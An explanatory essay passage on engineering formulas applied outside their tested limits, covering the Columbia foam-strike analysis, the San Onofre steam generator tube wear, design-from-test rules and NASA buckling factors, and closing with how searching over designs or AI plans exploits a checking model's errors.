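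The argument may also have counted the foam's low density twice. The slide lists the foam's density, 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, beside the size of the debris. If the calculation used that value, the predicted depths already accounted for the foam being lighter than ice, and only its softness was a reason to expect less damage than predicted.

The engineers had tests of foam striking tile, although the foam pieces were too small. Their tests on the carbon panels used projectiles of the wrong material and the wrong size. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* includes the finding that the briefings to mission managers did not discuss damage to the panels and that the managers did not ask about it.

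### Firing foam at the wing

The full-scale tests that the investigators needed also involved an extrapolation. The foam had hit Columbia at about 66,000 feet, where the air pressure is roughly 1 pound per square inch, but the large gas gun in Texas fired in ordinary air. Melis, Pereira and colleagues, in *Columbia Accident Investigation and Return-to-Flight Effort*, describe how NASA tested whether this mattered by having a laboratory fire small foam cylinders at force sensors in both thin and ordinary air. The foam broke up as it rebounded only in the thin air, but the impact forces were almost identical, so NASA accepted that the full-scale tests would be valid.

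Southwest Research Institute then fired 1.67-pound blocks of foam at panels from other shuttles. A panel from Discovery developed a 5.5-inch crack. The next test used a panel from Atlantis in the position where Columbia's wing had most likely failed. The foam hit it at 777 feet per second and 25.1 degrees, an angle that allowed for spin because the gun could not make the block rotate. It knocked a hole roughly 16 by 17 inches in the panel.

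That block carried about 15,700 foot-pounds of energy. The original design requirements called for the shuttle's heat protection to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the panels were far tougher than specified, but the foam was still enough to break one.

The ice-based formula had predicted penetration at this angle, so its original result was a better guide than the judgment used to discount it. That does not make the formula valid for foam. It calculated the depth of a crater, but the impact stressed a large part of the panel and broke whole pieces out of it, so the formula could not have predicted the size of the hole.

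Much smaller tests could also have cast doubt on the belief that foam was harmless to the panels. Melis and colleagues report shots at narrow strips of the carbon material with foam cylinders 1.25 inches in diameter and 3 inches long, only slightly larger than the biggest pieces used for Crater. The foam did no damage at 397 feet per second, but the strips cracked at 555 and 600, and one broke in two at 695. A narrow strip may be easier to break than a complete panel, but later tests on a model of the wing's leading edge also found that small pieces could do serious damage. According to Spaceflight Now, pieces as light as 0.044 pounds, less than 3% of the weight of the test block, could cause enough damage to endanger re-entry, depending on their speed and angle.

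The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for assessing debris damage, and recommended physics-based computer models. More detailed simulation methods existed in 2003, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because matching them to test data would take a long time. A later NASA tool, described in *Foam-on-Tile Damage Model*, gives an answer in less than a second. It covers only three types of foam, and it determines whether a strike will damage the tile before calculating the size of the hole.

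### How much the analysis mattered

The foam had damaged the wing before anyone ran Crater, so the analysis did not cause the accident, but it bore on whether NASA should look for damage. The engineers did not know exactly where the foam had hit, and they wanted photographs of Columbia in orbit to find out. NASA engineers and managers made three requests for images, but the shuttle's managers declined to obtain any.

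Crater was probably not the main reason for that decision. Before the analysis began, senior managers had already said that the strike was not a safety problem. The engineers' reassuring conclusion gave the managers little reason to reconsider, especially because nobody fully explained the assumptions and uncertainties to them.

Photographs might not have saved the crew. The findings compiled by Spaceflight Now describe a repair in orbit as high risk. The shuttle Atlantis might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight that the damage could be catastrophic. Boeing began its analysis over the weekend, on the third and fourth days, but the slides with the full results are dated the eighth day.

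### NASA-STD-7009

After the accident, NASA's administrator asked a group called the Diaz Team to find lessons for the whole agency. According to *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, one result was a standard for developing and using models. NASA issued an interim version in 2006 and the first full edition in 2008. The current version is NASA-STD-7009B, approved on March 5, 2024.

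Under this standard, a model's developers record its permissible uses, the purposes for which NASA formally allows it. These depend on the model's assumptions and the conditions in which tests have shown it works. Anyone who wants to use the model must record the proposed use and compare it with the permissible uses.

NASA requires a warning on the results when someone uses a model outside its limits or outside the conditions covered by its checks. The warning must identify the limit, state how far the user exceeded it, and assess the consequences for the results. A report to decision makers must also give the qualifications of the people who ran the model, and either estimate the uncertainty or state clearly that no estimate is available.

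For Crater, such a warning would have stated that the foam was 6 inches in diameter, that the limit was 2 inches, and that the effect on accuracy was unknown. The report would also have had to describe the analyst's limited experience with the program. Boeing's slide disclosed the difference in volume but did not explain that the formula might no longer be conservative.

The standard does not forbid extrapolation, so a team can still use a formula outside its limits for an urgent decision if the warning accompanies the result. NASA highly recommends the standard for models that support critical decisions, but each programme decides where it is mandatory and can adapt its requirements with approval. A draft of the companion handbook (NASA, 2026) adds an appendix on writing statements of use.

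## The San Onofre steam generators and a vibration the design checks left out

The engineers who assessed Columbia knew that the foam was outside Crater's limits, but those who designed new steam generators for California's San Onofre nuclear plant had no such warning. They checked the tubes for vibration by a standard method and found nearly twice the margin they needed. Within a year of start-up, hundreds of tubes at one of the plant's two reactors had worn against each other. The check had used flow speeds that were far too low and covered only one of the two directions in which the tubes could vibrate.

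### How flow makes tubes vibrate

A steam generator contains thousands of thin metal tubes, each bent into an upside-down U. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows inside the tubes and boils the water around them, making steam that drives a turbine. The tube walls keep the radioactive water separate, so a worn tube can let it escape. San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 had two steam generators each, and every new generator had 9,727 tubes, three quarters of an inch wide, with their centres an inch apart.

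Seven plates hold the straight parts of the tubes. Around the bends, flat strips called anti-vibration bars run between neighbouring columns of tubes, and the longest tubes cross 12 of these supports.

A mixture of steam and water rises past the bends. Its turbulence shakes the tubes slightly at any speed, but fluid-elastic instability is much more violent. When one tube moves, it changes the flow around its neighbours, which makes the flow push them too. Friction and the surrounding liquid damp the movement. Above a critical speed, the tubes take more energy from the flow than damping removes, and the vibration grows rapidly.

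### The Connors criterion

Engineers predict the critical speed with a correlation named after H.J. Connors, a researcher at Westinghouse. Connors blew air across a row of tubes held by piano wire and found the speed at which they began to whirl in ovals. The formula is

U/(f·D) = K·√(m·δ/(ρ·D²)).

U is the critical flow speed in the gaps between the tubes, f is a tube's natural frequency and D is its diameter. m is the tube's mass per metre, including the water inside it and the outside fluid that moves with it, and ρ is that outside fluid's density. The damping δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between one swing and the next as a vibration dies away. A δ of 0.094, which engineers also call 1.5% damping, makes each swing about 9% smaller than the last.

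To find K, experimenters raise the flow speed until the vibration suddenly grows, then divide U/(f·D) at that speed by the square root on the right. Connors's tests gave 9.9. Later experiments gave widely different values, partly because any error in the damping or density changes the calculated K. Designers therefore use a value near the bottom of the data. In a review attached to the NRC's inspection report *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), the engineer V.K. Dhir cites a recommended value of 3 for widely spaced tubes and a formula that gives about 2.3 for San Onofre's spacing. The manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, used 2.4 with 1.5% damping, as ASME suggested.

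Dhir also calculated critical speeds for conditions like those at San Onofre, with K at 3 and a natural frequency of 34 cycles per second. The table lists the results, converted to metres per second.

| Steam as a share of volume | No damping from supports | Supports add 1% | Supports add 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

Dry steam provides almost no damping, so the critical speed is very low unless the supports add some. The tubes are therefore most vulnerable where the mixture is nearly all steam and the bars press on them lightly.

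### The direction the check left out

A bent tube can vibrate out of the plane of its U, towards the columns on either side, or within that plane. The bars between the columns block out-of-plane movement, but a tube moving within the plane slides along the bars, and little except friction restrains it.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries checked only the out-of-plane movement. A U-shaped tube is stiffer within its own plane, so designers assumed out-of-plane instability would always come first and that preventing it would also prevent in-plane instability. No steam generator in service was known to have had in-plane instability. Mitsubishi's *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear* cites a Japanese engineering guideline which held that designers did not need to consider in-plane instability if they had controlled the out-of-plane kind. ASME's guidance, in an optional part of its code, Appendix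 N, also dealt with out-of-plane vibration.

Laboratory researchers had seen signs of the problem. A 1983 study of flat bars recommended more research because the bars might not adequately restrain in-plane movement. In 2005 Janzen and colleagues published experiments showing that U-shaped tubes in air and water could become unstable both in plane and out of plane. The in-plane instability needed about twice the flow speed, which supported the designers' assumption that out-of-plane instability would come first. The plant's owner, Southern California Edison, approved the vibration analysis in January 2008.

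The stability ratio is the flow speed divided by the critical speed, and it must stay below 1. Mitsubishi's highest value was 0.54, even with one of the 12 supports assumed not to work.

To make the bars more effective, the designers also used more of them than other manufacturers did and aimed for almost no gap between bar and tube, while avoiding heavy contact that could dent the tubes. This restrained out-of-plane movement well but left little friction to resist movement within the plane.

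### The 2012 leak

On January 31, 2012, radiation monitors detected a leak in a Unit 3 steam generator that had run for about 11 months. Operators reduced power and shut the reactor down within hours. The NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), a special inspection team's July report, puts the leak at about 75 gallons a day, half of what the plant's licence allowed. The estimated radiation dose to the public was less than a millionth of the annual limit.

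The condition of the other tubes was more serious. The licence required them to withstand three times the normal pressure difference, which meant a test pressure of 5,250 pounds per square inch. Edison tested 129 of them in March, and eight failed, the weakest at 2,874 pounds per square inch. Three of the eight leaked about 4.5 gallons a minute each before reaching the pressure that represented a broken steam line. The limit for such an accident was 0.5 gallons a minute for the whole generator.

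Unit 2, whose new generators had run for about twice as long, was already shut down for refuelling. The table gives the number of tubes with each kind of wear, and many tubes had more than one kind.

| Where the tubes had worn | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Against another tube | 2 | 326 |
| At anti-vibration bars | 1,399 | 1,767 |
| At support plates | 299 | 463 |
| At retainer bars | 6 | 4 |

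The wear between tubes showed that the tubes had swung far enough within their planes to hit each other. Many of the wear marks at the anti-vibration bars also extended past the edges of the bars, which is consistent with the tubes sliding along them.

### How FIT-III underestimated the flow

Mitsubishi's research centre had calculated the flow with its own program, FIT-III. The steam generator department then entered the resulting speeds and densities into a second program, which applied the Connors formula. After the leak, the NRC, Mitsubishi and Westinghouse each repeated the flow calculation with versions of ATHOS, a program widely used in the industry, and the French company AREVA repeated it with its own program. All four calculated much faster and drier flow than FIT-III had.

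| Quantity | FIT-III | ATHOS |
|---|---|---|
| Peak steam share by volume | 95% | 99.6% |
| Peak steam share by mass | 67% | 91% |
| Peak speed at one tube that both programs covered | 2.5 m/s | 5.2 m/s (NRC), 5.6 m/s (Mitsubishi) |

The small difference in steam by volume means that liquid filled 0.4% of the space instead of 5%, less than a tenth as much. The NRC concluded in 2013 that FIT-III's speeds across the bends were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 3 and that its densities there were too high by a similar factor.

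The cause took a long time to establish. The NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), a follow-up report from November, describes Mitsubishi's evaluation as still unfinished. Mitsubishi eventually traced much of the error to the definition of the gap between tubes. ASME's formula for the speed in the gap is

gap speed = approach speed × P/(P − D),

where P is the distance between tube centres and D is the tube diameter of 0.75 inches. For this arrangement, ASME takes P as the 1-inch distance between nearest neighbours, so the flow speeds up by a factor of 4. FIT-III's output used the 1.73-inch distance measured across the flow, which gives a factor of only 1.77. That choice alone makes the speed too low by a factor of about 2.3. Mitsubishi also found differences in how the two programs treated pressure losses and the density of the mixture.

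The errors in speed and density partly cancelled, because less dense steam pushes less on the tubes. All else equal, the stability ratio is proportional to the speed times the square root of the density. If the speed is too low by a factor of 2.75 and the density too high by the same factor, the ratio comes out about 40% too low. The NRC estimated the error at 20 to 40%.

Mitsubishi had multiplied FIT-III's average speeds by 1.5 and called this conservative. The NRC team found in Mitsubishi's analysis that the multiplier was needed to match test results, so it was a correction and added no margin. The team was also not convinced that FIT-III had been adequately validated. Mitsubishi had compared it with ATHOS and with experiments at a French test facility, but had not tested a model of the San Onofre design.

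### Doubts before the design was approved

Edison's staff questioned FIT-III's results many times during the design and then accepted them. Mitsubishi's consultants also raised concerns, which the company did not rigorously evaluate. The NRC found letters, e-mails and meeting minutes from 2006 or earlier that pointed to possible problems with the steam content, the gap speeds and the bars.

Mitsubishi responded to the doubts about flow speed by comparing San Onofre with its other steam generators that had the same triangular tube layout. It had also used FIT-III to calculate the flow in those generators, so an error in how the program defined the gap would have affected both sides of the comparison. Mitsubishi did not compare the speeds with those in other generators of similar size. The reports that Edison approved in 2008 included both tube spacings, 1.0 and 1.73 inches, but nobody noticed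 that the program had used the wrong one to calculate the gap speed.

The design team knew that the steam content would be higher than in earlier designs. It considered widening the channel that returns water to the bottom of the generator, enlarging the flow openings in the support plates, and removing a plate, but rejected each change because of its side effects. One concern was that such changes could make it harder to install the generators under a federal rule that lets owners modify a plant without prior NRC approval.

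### Why Unit 3 wore faster

The two units had the same design and almost the same flow, so the flow alone cannot explain why Unit 3 had 326 tubes with tube-to-tube wear and Unit 2 had two. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries attributes the difference to better manufacturing of Unit 3. When making that unit, the company pressed the bars with more force to reduce their twist, and made the bars and tubes more uniform. It calculates that the bars in Unit 2, being less regular, pressed on the tubes about twice as hard on average, in which case the friction that protected Unit 2 would have been partly accidental.

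Consultants to the NRC doubted some of this evidence. They noted that the measured gaps at the outermost tubes did not show that Unit 3 was looser, and that electrical measurements of the gaps were almost identical in two generators, one from each unit, that had worn very differently. The inspectors agreed but noted that Mitsubishi's later analysis relied mainly on bar twist. The NRC had not finished reviewing that analysis when the plant closed. Mitsubishi's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

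Unit 3's generators had also needed major repairs to a cracked weld before delivery, during which each generator was rotated about 300 extra times. Edison judged it very unlikely that the repairs had caused the wear, and the NRC considered Edison's analysis thorough.

### Three separate problems

The 1.73-inch spacing was a wrong input. It would have been wrong in any steam generator with this tube layout, however familiar the design.

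Mitsubishi had no experience with generators of this size and steam content. Its generators at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had tubes of the same diameter and spacing and had run for more than three fuel cycles without wear at the bends, but they were smaller and contained less steam. Some of San Onofre's retainer bars, which hold the anti-vibration bars in place, were also unusually long, at 24 inches compared with 7 to 13 inches in other designs, and their natural frequency was about a fifth as high. Mitsubishi did not analyze their vibration because it had not done so for earlier generators. The bars vibrated and wore into nearby tubes, mainly in Unit 2.

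The design checks at San Onofre left out a mechanism, in-plane instability. Covering it required a second check alongside the out-of-plane one, with its own frequencies, damping and value of K. By contrast, the fatigue curves described earlier left out a variable, the effect of reactor water, which an extra factor could account for.

Mitsubishi and the NRC disagree about how much the wrong input mattered. Mitsubishi argues that ATHOS would still have shown enough margin against out-of-plane instability with every bar working. The designers might have added another bar, but would not have designed against in-plane movement. The NRC kept Mitsubishi's original assumption that one support does not work and found that some tubes then had stability ratios above 1, so Mitsubishi should have rejected the design under its own design rule.

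Mitsubishi and Dhir also differ about the order of events. Mitsubishi found no sign of out-of-plane instability in any tube. Dhir expected that this instability came first, where the bars were not touching the tubes, and then set off the in-plane movement. If Dhir is right, the out-of-plane check was more relevant to the failure than Mitsubishi's account suggests. The wear marks show in-plane movement but are weaker evidence of what started it.

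With correct speeds, the designers would probably still not have predicted this failure, but most of the apparent margin would have disappeared. ATHOS showed a large region with speeds above 6 metres per second, and published experiments suggested that instability could begin at such speeds in bundles of this kind. A designer who saw this would have had good reason to test a model or change the design.

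### A damping formula outside its range

Edison plugged the most vulnerable tubes in Unit 2 and proposed to restart it at 70% power, with an inspection after five months. Several of the supporting analyses used another correlation, for squeeze-film damping, outside its tested conditions. This damping occurs when a moving tube squeezes liquid out of a narrow gap. The correlation was based on data from tubes passing through holes in plates, at 30 to 500 cycles per second, but Edison's analysts applied it to flat bars and to frequencies of about 5 to 20. The predicted damping is inversely proportional to frequency, so at 5 cycles per second it is six times as large as at 30.

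NRC inspectors questioned this, and in March 2013 a Canadian laboratory tested the formula on a rig it had kept since 1988. At about 9 cycles per second in water, a tube with no support in the middle had 0.76% damping. Adding a plate with a drilled hole raised the damping to 1.23%. With flat bars and in-plane movement, damping was still 0.76%, so the bars added almost nothing. Some later tests showed extra damping, possibly because the tube also moved sideways or pressed against a bar.

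Edison decided it had to revise its analyses, but before finishing them it announced on June 7, 2013, that both reactors would close permanently. The NRC ended its review without deciding whether the restart plan was adequate. In September it found that Edison had failed to verify the generators' design. It rated the violation as having very low safety significance for Unit 2 and, in a preliminary finding, low to moderate significance for Unit 3.

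### Later tests and Appendix N

After the leak, Mitsubishi and Westinghouse both adapted the Connors formula to in-plane movement. Their results depended heavily on how many bars in a row they assumed were ineffective, and experiments had not verified those assumptions.

In 2014 the NRC asked the industry what it was doing about the problem, because a steam generator that is stable when new may become unstable later. Plugged tubes, deposits and power increases change the flow, and wear can loosen the bars. EPRI's steam generator programme ran tests to find when in-plane instability begins. Classe (2021), in *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station Lessons Learned*, told the NRC that the tests were complete and that the programme considered no operating US steam generator susceptible to it. The programme had also worked with an ASME committee to add guidance for new steam generators to Appendix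 N.

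## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases differ in whether anyone had stated a limit, who had reason to doubt the formula, and whether its errors were on the safe side.

| Case | Was a limit stated? | What lay outside the limit or the tests | Who could have known | Which way the error ran | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat transfer in pipes | Yes, but often wider than the data | Reynolds numbers above about 50,000, in the old data found for Dittus-Boelter | Anyone who traced the original tests | Both ways; unsafe for cooling in slow flow | New measurements and formulas, but the old ranges stay in print |
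| Metal fatigue | Only a general warning about corrosion | Hot reactor water | The code committee, and laboratories by the early 1990s | Unsafe: predicted life too long | A correction factor for water |
| Boiling in reactors (NSP2) | Yes | Nothing: the weak region was inside the proposed limits | NRC reviewers, before approval | Safe on average, with too little margin in one region | NuScale removed the region |
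| Shear in concrete | No limit on depth | Members much deeper than the 13-inch average | Researchers, from 1967 | Unsafe: predicted strength too high | A size factor in 2019 |
| Welded steel joints | No limit on depth | Beams deeper than 24 inches | The Berkeley researchers, from 1969 | Unsafe: joints broke too early | Approval within tested limits |
| Crater | Yes | Foam three times the maximum diameter | The engineers, who reported it | Safe for tile in later tests | Mandatory warnings on results |
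| San Onofre tubes | None that covered the problem | Vibration within the plane of the bends | Researchers, from 1983 | Unsafe: the check missed the vibration | New tests and design guidance |

In every case someone, though usually not the designer, had evidence of the problem before most engineers recognized it. Kani's tests of deep concrete beams came 52 years before ACI changed its formula, and the Berkeley warning about untested beam sizes came 25 years before Northridge. These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Researchers often ask for more tests, and a list of failures leaves out the warnings that were not followed by a failure.

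### How engineers set ranges

Many limits are based on the range of the tests. AISC's first limits for the reduced beam section were close to the sizes of the beams that laboratories had tested to failure, and NuScale used statistics to set limits that covered most of its data.

Other limits mark the edge of a physical regime rather than the end of the available data. For example, laboratories have plenty of measurements below the usual lower limit on the Reynolds number in the Dittus-Boelter equation.

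Convention also helps set some limits, such as the customary ten million cycles in fatigue tests. Committees use their judgment to set others, for example when AISC's panels agree on larger beam sizes.

The origin of a limit affects how risky it is to exceed it. Prandtl's friction law worked well far beyond the data used to set its constants, where the flow was still turbulent. The Dittus-Boelter equation fails badly for water at a Reynolds number of 2,000, only slightly below the point where turbulence begins. An engineer cannot tell from the printed number alone whether the physics changes there or the tests stopped there.

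### Which failures a printed limit would have stopped

A depth limit in the 1963 concrete code would have dealt with the problem directly, because every designer knows how thick a slab is. If the committee had restricted the formula to members up to 24 inches deep, for example, engineers would have had to add stirrups, run tests or find another method for thicker slabs.

A 24-inch limit on welded steel beams would have excluded the deeper beams that cracked at Northridge, but it would not have made the joint safe. Most of the joints Engelhardt and Husain tested at or below that depth also failed early. Brittle weld metal was a problem in shallower beams too, and the code set no limit on it.

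The fatigue code already included a warning about corrosive environments, but a reactor cannot operate without water, so designers needed a correction factor for its effect on fatigue more than a stricter limit.

In the other cases, a printed limit either already existed or would not have helped. Boeing's engineers knew they had exceeded Crater's limit, while the untested heat transfer conditions and NSP2's weak region were inside the published or proposed limits. At San Onofre, the design check left out in-plane vibration and used a flow speed that was too low. An input that is too low can pass a range check that the true value would fail.

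### Rules for designing outside the range

A strict limit is practical only if designers have some way to go beyond it. BSI's *Eurocode* (2002) is the British edition of EN 1990, which sets the basis for the European structural codes. Its Annex D gives guidance on designing from tests, for example when no adequate calculation method exists. Under the annex, results are "valid only for the specifications and load characteristics considered in the tests", and an engineer should have additional information from earlier tests or theory to extrapolate from them. BSI (2026) has since published a newer edition.

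Under Annex D, the engineer agrees on a plan with the laboratory before testing. The plan states the range of validity, how the specimen might fail, and any conversion needed from specimen to structure, such as for scale. If there is serious doubt about which type of failure will govern, pilot tests come first. Afterwards, the engineer compares the failures with the predictions and looks for an explanation of any large difference. That last step might have slowed the adoption of California's bolted-web joint, since four of the five tested in 1972 broke abruptly.

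One of the methods in Annex D calculates the design strength directly from the tests:

design strength = η·m·(1 − k·V).

Here m is the mean strength in the tests and V is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The number k comes from a table and is larger when there are fewer tests. The conversion factor η accounts for uncertainties that the tests do not cover. The table below assumes a mean strength of 100 kilonewtons, with V = 0.10 and η = 1.

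| Number of tests | Design strength if V comes only from these tests (kN) | Design strength if V was already known (kN) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 66 |
| 5 | 22 | 66 |
| 10 | 55 | 68 |
| 30 | 66 | 69 |
| Unlimited | 70 | 70 |

Four tests cannot justify any load if the engineer does not know the scatter beforehand, because k is 11.4 and the calculated strength is negative. They are much more useful if the engineer already knows how much the strength of similar parts varies.

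The size of these penalties depends partly on convention. Suppose an engineer has 20 tests and wants to estimate the strength that 95% of parts will exceed. Annex D subtracts 1.76 standard deviations from the mean, while the NRC's method for reactor fuel subtracts 2.396. The European figure corresponds to about 75% confidence and the NRC's to 95%. Annex D then divides the result by another safety factor, so European structures are not necessarily less safe.

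The Steel Deck Institute's *North American Specification for the Design of Cold-Formed Steel Structural Members* (AISI S100, 2024) covers members bent from steel sheet at room temperature. According to Structure magazine (2018), the 2016 edition gives designers three ways to find the strength of members that its ordinary rules do not cover: testing, analysis with confirmatory tests, or analysis alone with prescribed safety factors.

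A designer who relies on analysis alone avoids the cost of testing but must accept a lower permitted load. Dlubal's *AISI Table B4.1-1 Applicability Limits* (2023), a help page from a software company, summarizes the rule for cross-sections outside the specification's limits: "higher safety factors Ω or lower resistance factors Φ are applied". A resistance factor multiplies the calculated strength, so lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80, for example, reduces the permitted load by 11%. Dlubal's program checks the limits by default, but the user can turn the check off.

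### Why a larger margin may not be enough

A modest penalty is reasonable if the member fails in the same way as those tested and the formula is only slightly less accurate for it, but it would not have been enough for thick concrete slabs. An engineer who had tested only the small Toronto strip would have needed a conversion factor η of about 0.36 to predict the shear stress at which the four-metre strip failed.

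Repeating the small test would not have revealed that factor, because tests at one size measure only the scatter at that size. Annex D provides a table for k but not for η. It lists influences that tests may not cover well enough, including size, duration and environment, and requires the engineer to account for them in the calculation. Accounting for them requires either a theory or tests that vary the influence.

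A margin large enough for the worst case can also be very wasteful in other cases. To make the old concrete formula safe for the four-metre strip, ACI would have had to reduce its predictions by 62% for every beam, including the shallow ones for which it was already accurate.

If the calculation leaves out a mechanism, a larger margin may not help. At San Onofre, a larger margin against out-of-plane vibration might not have stopped the tubes from vibrating in-plane.

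### Do bridge failures follow a thirty-year cycle?

The concrete slabs and steel frames fit a pattern in which a design works well, engineers make it larger or lighter, and eventually it fails from a cause that did not matter at the original size. In 1977 the civil engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker studied this pattern in large metal bridges and found that major collapses had occurred about thirty years apart. Henry Petroski, an engineering professor at Duke University, popularized the idea.

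Discover magazine lists the cases as the bridge collapses at the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and West Gate in 1970. They occurred 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. In American Scientist, Petroski quotes Sibly's description of the failures as "due to the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures". Before each collapse, engineers had been building longer or more slender bridges, trusting their analysis more, or reducing safety factors.

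If the first and last of five collapses are 123 years apart and the other three happen at random times between them, the chance that every gap is between 28 and 33 years is about 1 in 3,900. This assumes that nobody chose the five from a longer list. A list of 20 collapses contains 15,504 possible groups of five, and if the dates were random, about four of those groups would be just as evenly spaced relative to the time they span.

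Other collapses could have been included, such as the Quebec Bridge's second failure in 1916, when its centre span fell during construction. It may be reasonable to count only failures caused by stretching a design, but whoever decides which ones qualify already knows the dates.

Petroski also made a forecast, which is a better test. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, he predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically around 2000. But American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004) gives footbridges as the latest example of the cycle. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, swayed under crowds in 2000 and closed for repairs, but it did not collapse. An article published by AISC (2006) suggested that the closure could count as the expected failure, or that the real one might be late, and that the next could come around 2030.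 After a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range". The forecast is hard to prove wrong if either a swaying footbridge or a collapse seven years late could fulfil it.

The cases in the table above do not follow a common schedule either. The welded steel joint failed at Northridge 22 years after the second series of Berkeley tests, while tubes at San Onofre wore through within a year. The concrete formula stayed in the code for 56 years before ACI added a size factor, a change linked more clearly to research on large beams than to any collapse. Brady (2013) asks in *The 30 year failure cycle* whether the pattern in bridge failures is a coincidence. The dates are weak evidence for a cycle, but much stronger evidence shows that extending a successful design can cause failures. How far a design departs from those tested is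 therefore a more useful warning than the number of years since the last disaster.

### When old limits are too strict

An overly strict rule gets less attention than an unsafe one because it adds cost or weight to every design rather than causing a collapse. The added weight matters a great deal in rockets, where a heavier structure leaves less capacity for payload.

A rocket's fuel tank is a thin-walled cylinder, and a load on its end can make the wall buckle. For a smooth cylinder made of a typical metal, theory gives the buckling stress as

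σ = 0.605·E·t/r,

where E is the stiffness of the metal, t the thickness of the wall and r the radius. From the late 1920s, laboratories found that real cylinders buckled at much lower loads, sometimes only 10% of the theoretical value. Researchers later traced most of the difference to small dents and waves in the wall.

Designers could not yet calculate the effect of these imperfections. In 1965 NASA issued SP-8007, a guide that told them to multiply the theoretical load by a "knockdown factor". The formula for smooth cylinders under end loads is

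γ = 1 − 0.901·(1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = √(r/t)/16.

NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), the second revision of the guide, describes the curve as a lower bound to test data, mostly from 1928 to 1960, including about 200 compression tests. The factor is 0.58 when the radius is 100 times the thickness, 0.32 at 500 times, and 0.18 at 1,500 times, which is the formula's stated limit. For an aluminium cylinder with a radius of 200 inches and a wall 0.4 inches thick, theory predicts buckling at about 13,000 pounds per square inch, but the guide allows only about 4,300.

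A lower bound was sensible when nobody could predict the effect of a dent, but it bases every design on the worst specimens. NASA notes that high-precision tests often reach 70 to 90% of the theoretical load. Even so, the curve is not conservative everywhere. A very long cylinder can bow sideways like a column at a lower load than the formula predicts, and NASA advises caution when the length is more than five times the radius because no tests have confirmed the factor there.

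Some of the guide's other factors were based on little evidence. The factor for unstiffened cylinders made of layered materials came from tests of only 12 cylinders, and the factor for sandwich walls came from two theoretical studies. For tanks with stiffening ribs, SP-8007 recommended a factor of 0.75, while another NASA report from the same period recommended 0.65. Hilburger found in *Developing the Next Generation Shell Buckling Design Factors and Technologies* that the two publications had used different sets of tests, although they shared an author.

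Hilburger also recommended excluding two of the test reports because of doubts about their quality. Without them, the lowest result Hilburger lists for the 0.65 factor is 0.86. But three of the test series behind the 0.75 factor include results between 0.70 and 0.74, so some caution was justified. Designers often applied a formula for unstiffened cylinders to ribbed tanks, presumably because it gave the lowest factor, though NASA had not intended it for that purpose.

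In 2007 NASA began a project to develop better factors. Its engineers crushed four cylinders 8 feet in diameter and then one 27.5 feet in diameter and 20 feet tall. *NASA's successful 'can crush' will aid heavy-lift rocket design* (2011) reports that the larger cylinder failed at almost a million pounds, while more than 800 sensors recorded its deformation. The project used such tests to check computer models that account for imperfections in the wall. This approach needs far fewer tests than building a new lower-bound curve.

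Lovejoy, Hilburger and Chunchu calculated in *Effects of Buckling Knockdown Factor, Internal Pressure and Material on the Design* that raising the buckling knockdown factor from 0.65 to 0.85 would make the walls of unpressurized ribbed cylinders 18 to 24% lighter with one aluminium alloy and 4 to 13% lighter with two others. The first alloy was available only in thinner plate, which limited the height of the ribs and increased the weight penalty of the low factor. For composite sandwich walls, Schultz, Sleight and colleagues (2016) estimated savings of 4 to 19% in *Buckling Design and Imperfection Sensitivity of Sandwich Composite Launch-Vehicle Shell Structures*.

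NASA said the new standards could reduce a vehicle's weight by 20%. That figure may be optimistic for a complete rocket, because the design studies covered only walls without joints or openings.

The 2020 revision keeps the old curve for early design and for parts where buckling is not the main concern. It also adds two less conservative methods. The more detailed one simulates the cylinder with its measured or worst expected imperfections. Designers can rely on analysis alone only if the model has first been checked against tests, with a goal of agreement within 10%. Engineers had already designed the space shuttle's booster cases this way, which saved weight and allowed launches in stronger winds.

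Reducing an overly cautious factor carries a risk. Hilburger warned that the old factors might also be covering effects that designers had not considered separately. Changes in stiffness at welds may be one such effect. *Test and Analysis Correlation of a Large-Scale, Orthogrid-Stiffened Metallic Cylinder* reports the project's finding that these changes can greatly reduce the buckling load. Hilburger's solution was to give such effects their own terms in the new factors, so that engineers could adjust them as a design developed.

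According to Kwapien (2026), many designers still use factors from older structures or unpressurized tests, even for pressurized tanks. Internal pressure makes a tank's wall less sensitive to dents, so these factors can make the tank heavier than it needs to be.

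## What the practice suggests for models that check AI plans

In the earlier cases, people chose a design and then used a formula to check it. Engineers now often let a program search thousands of designs for the one with the best predicted result. Some AI safety researchers also want to check AI systems' plans against a model of the world before anyone carries them out. In both arrangements, a program may choose a design or plan because the model's prediction for it is favourable, and some predictions are favourable only because they are wrong.

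### How a search finds a model's errors

Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true strength of 100, and a formula predicts each one's strength with a random error whose standard deviation is 5. If an engineer picks a design for its appearance, the prediction will be right on average. But the highest prediction, which a program might use to pick a design, will be about 116, because the largest of 1,000 random errors averages 3.24 standard deviations. A margin of 1.645 standard deviations, about 8 here, would cover 95% of designs picked for other reasons, but it is only about half the expected error for the design the program picks.

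This calculation treats the errors as independent. In practice, similar designs have similar errors, so the effect of choosing among 1,000 of them is smaller. But a program that can try any input will also try inputs far from the data, where the errors may be much larger than 5.

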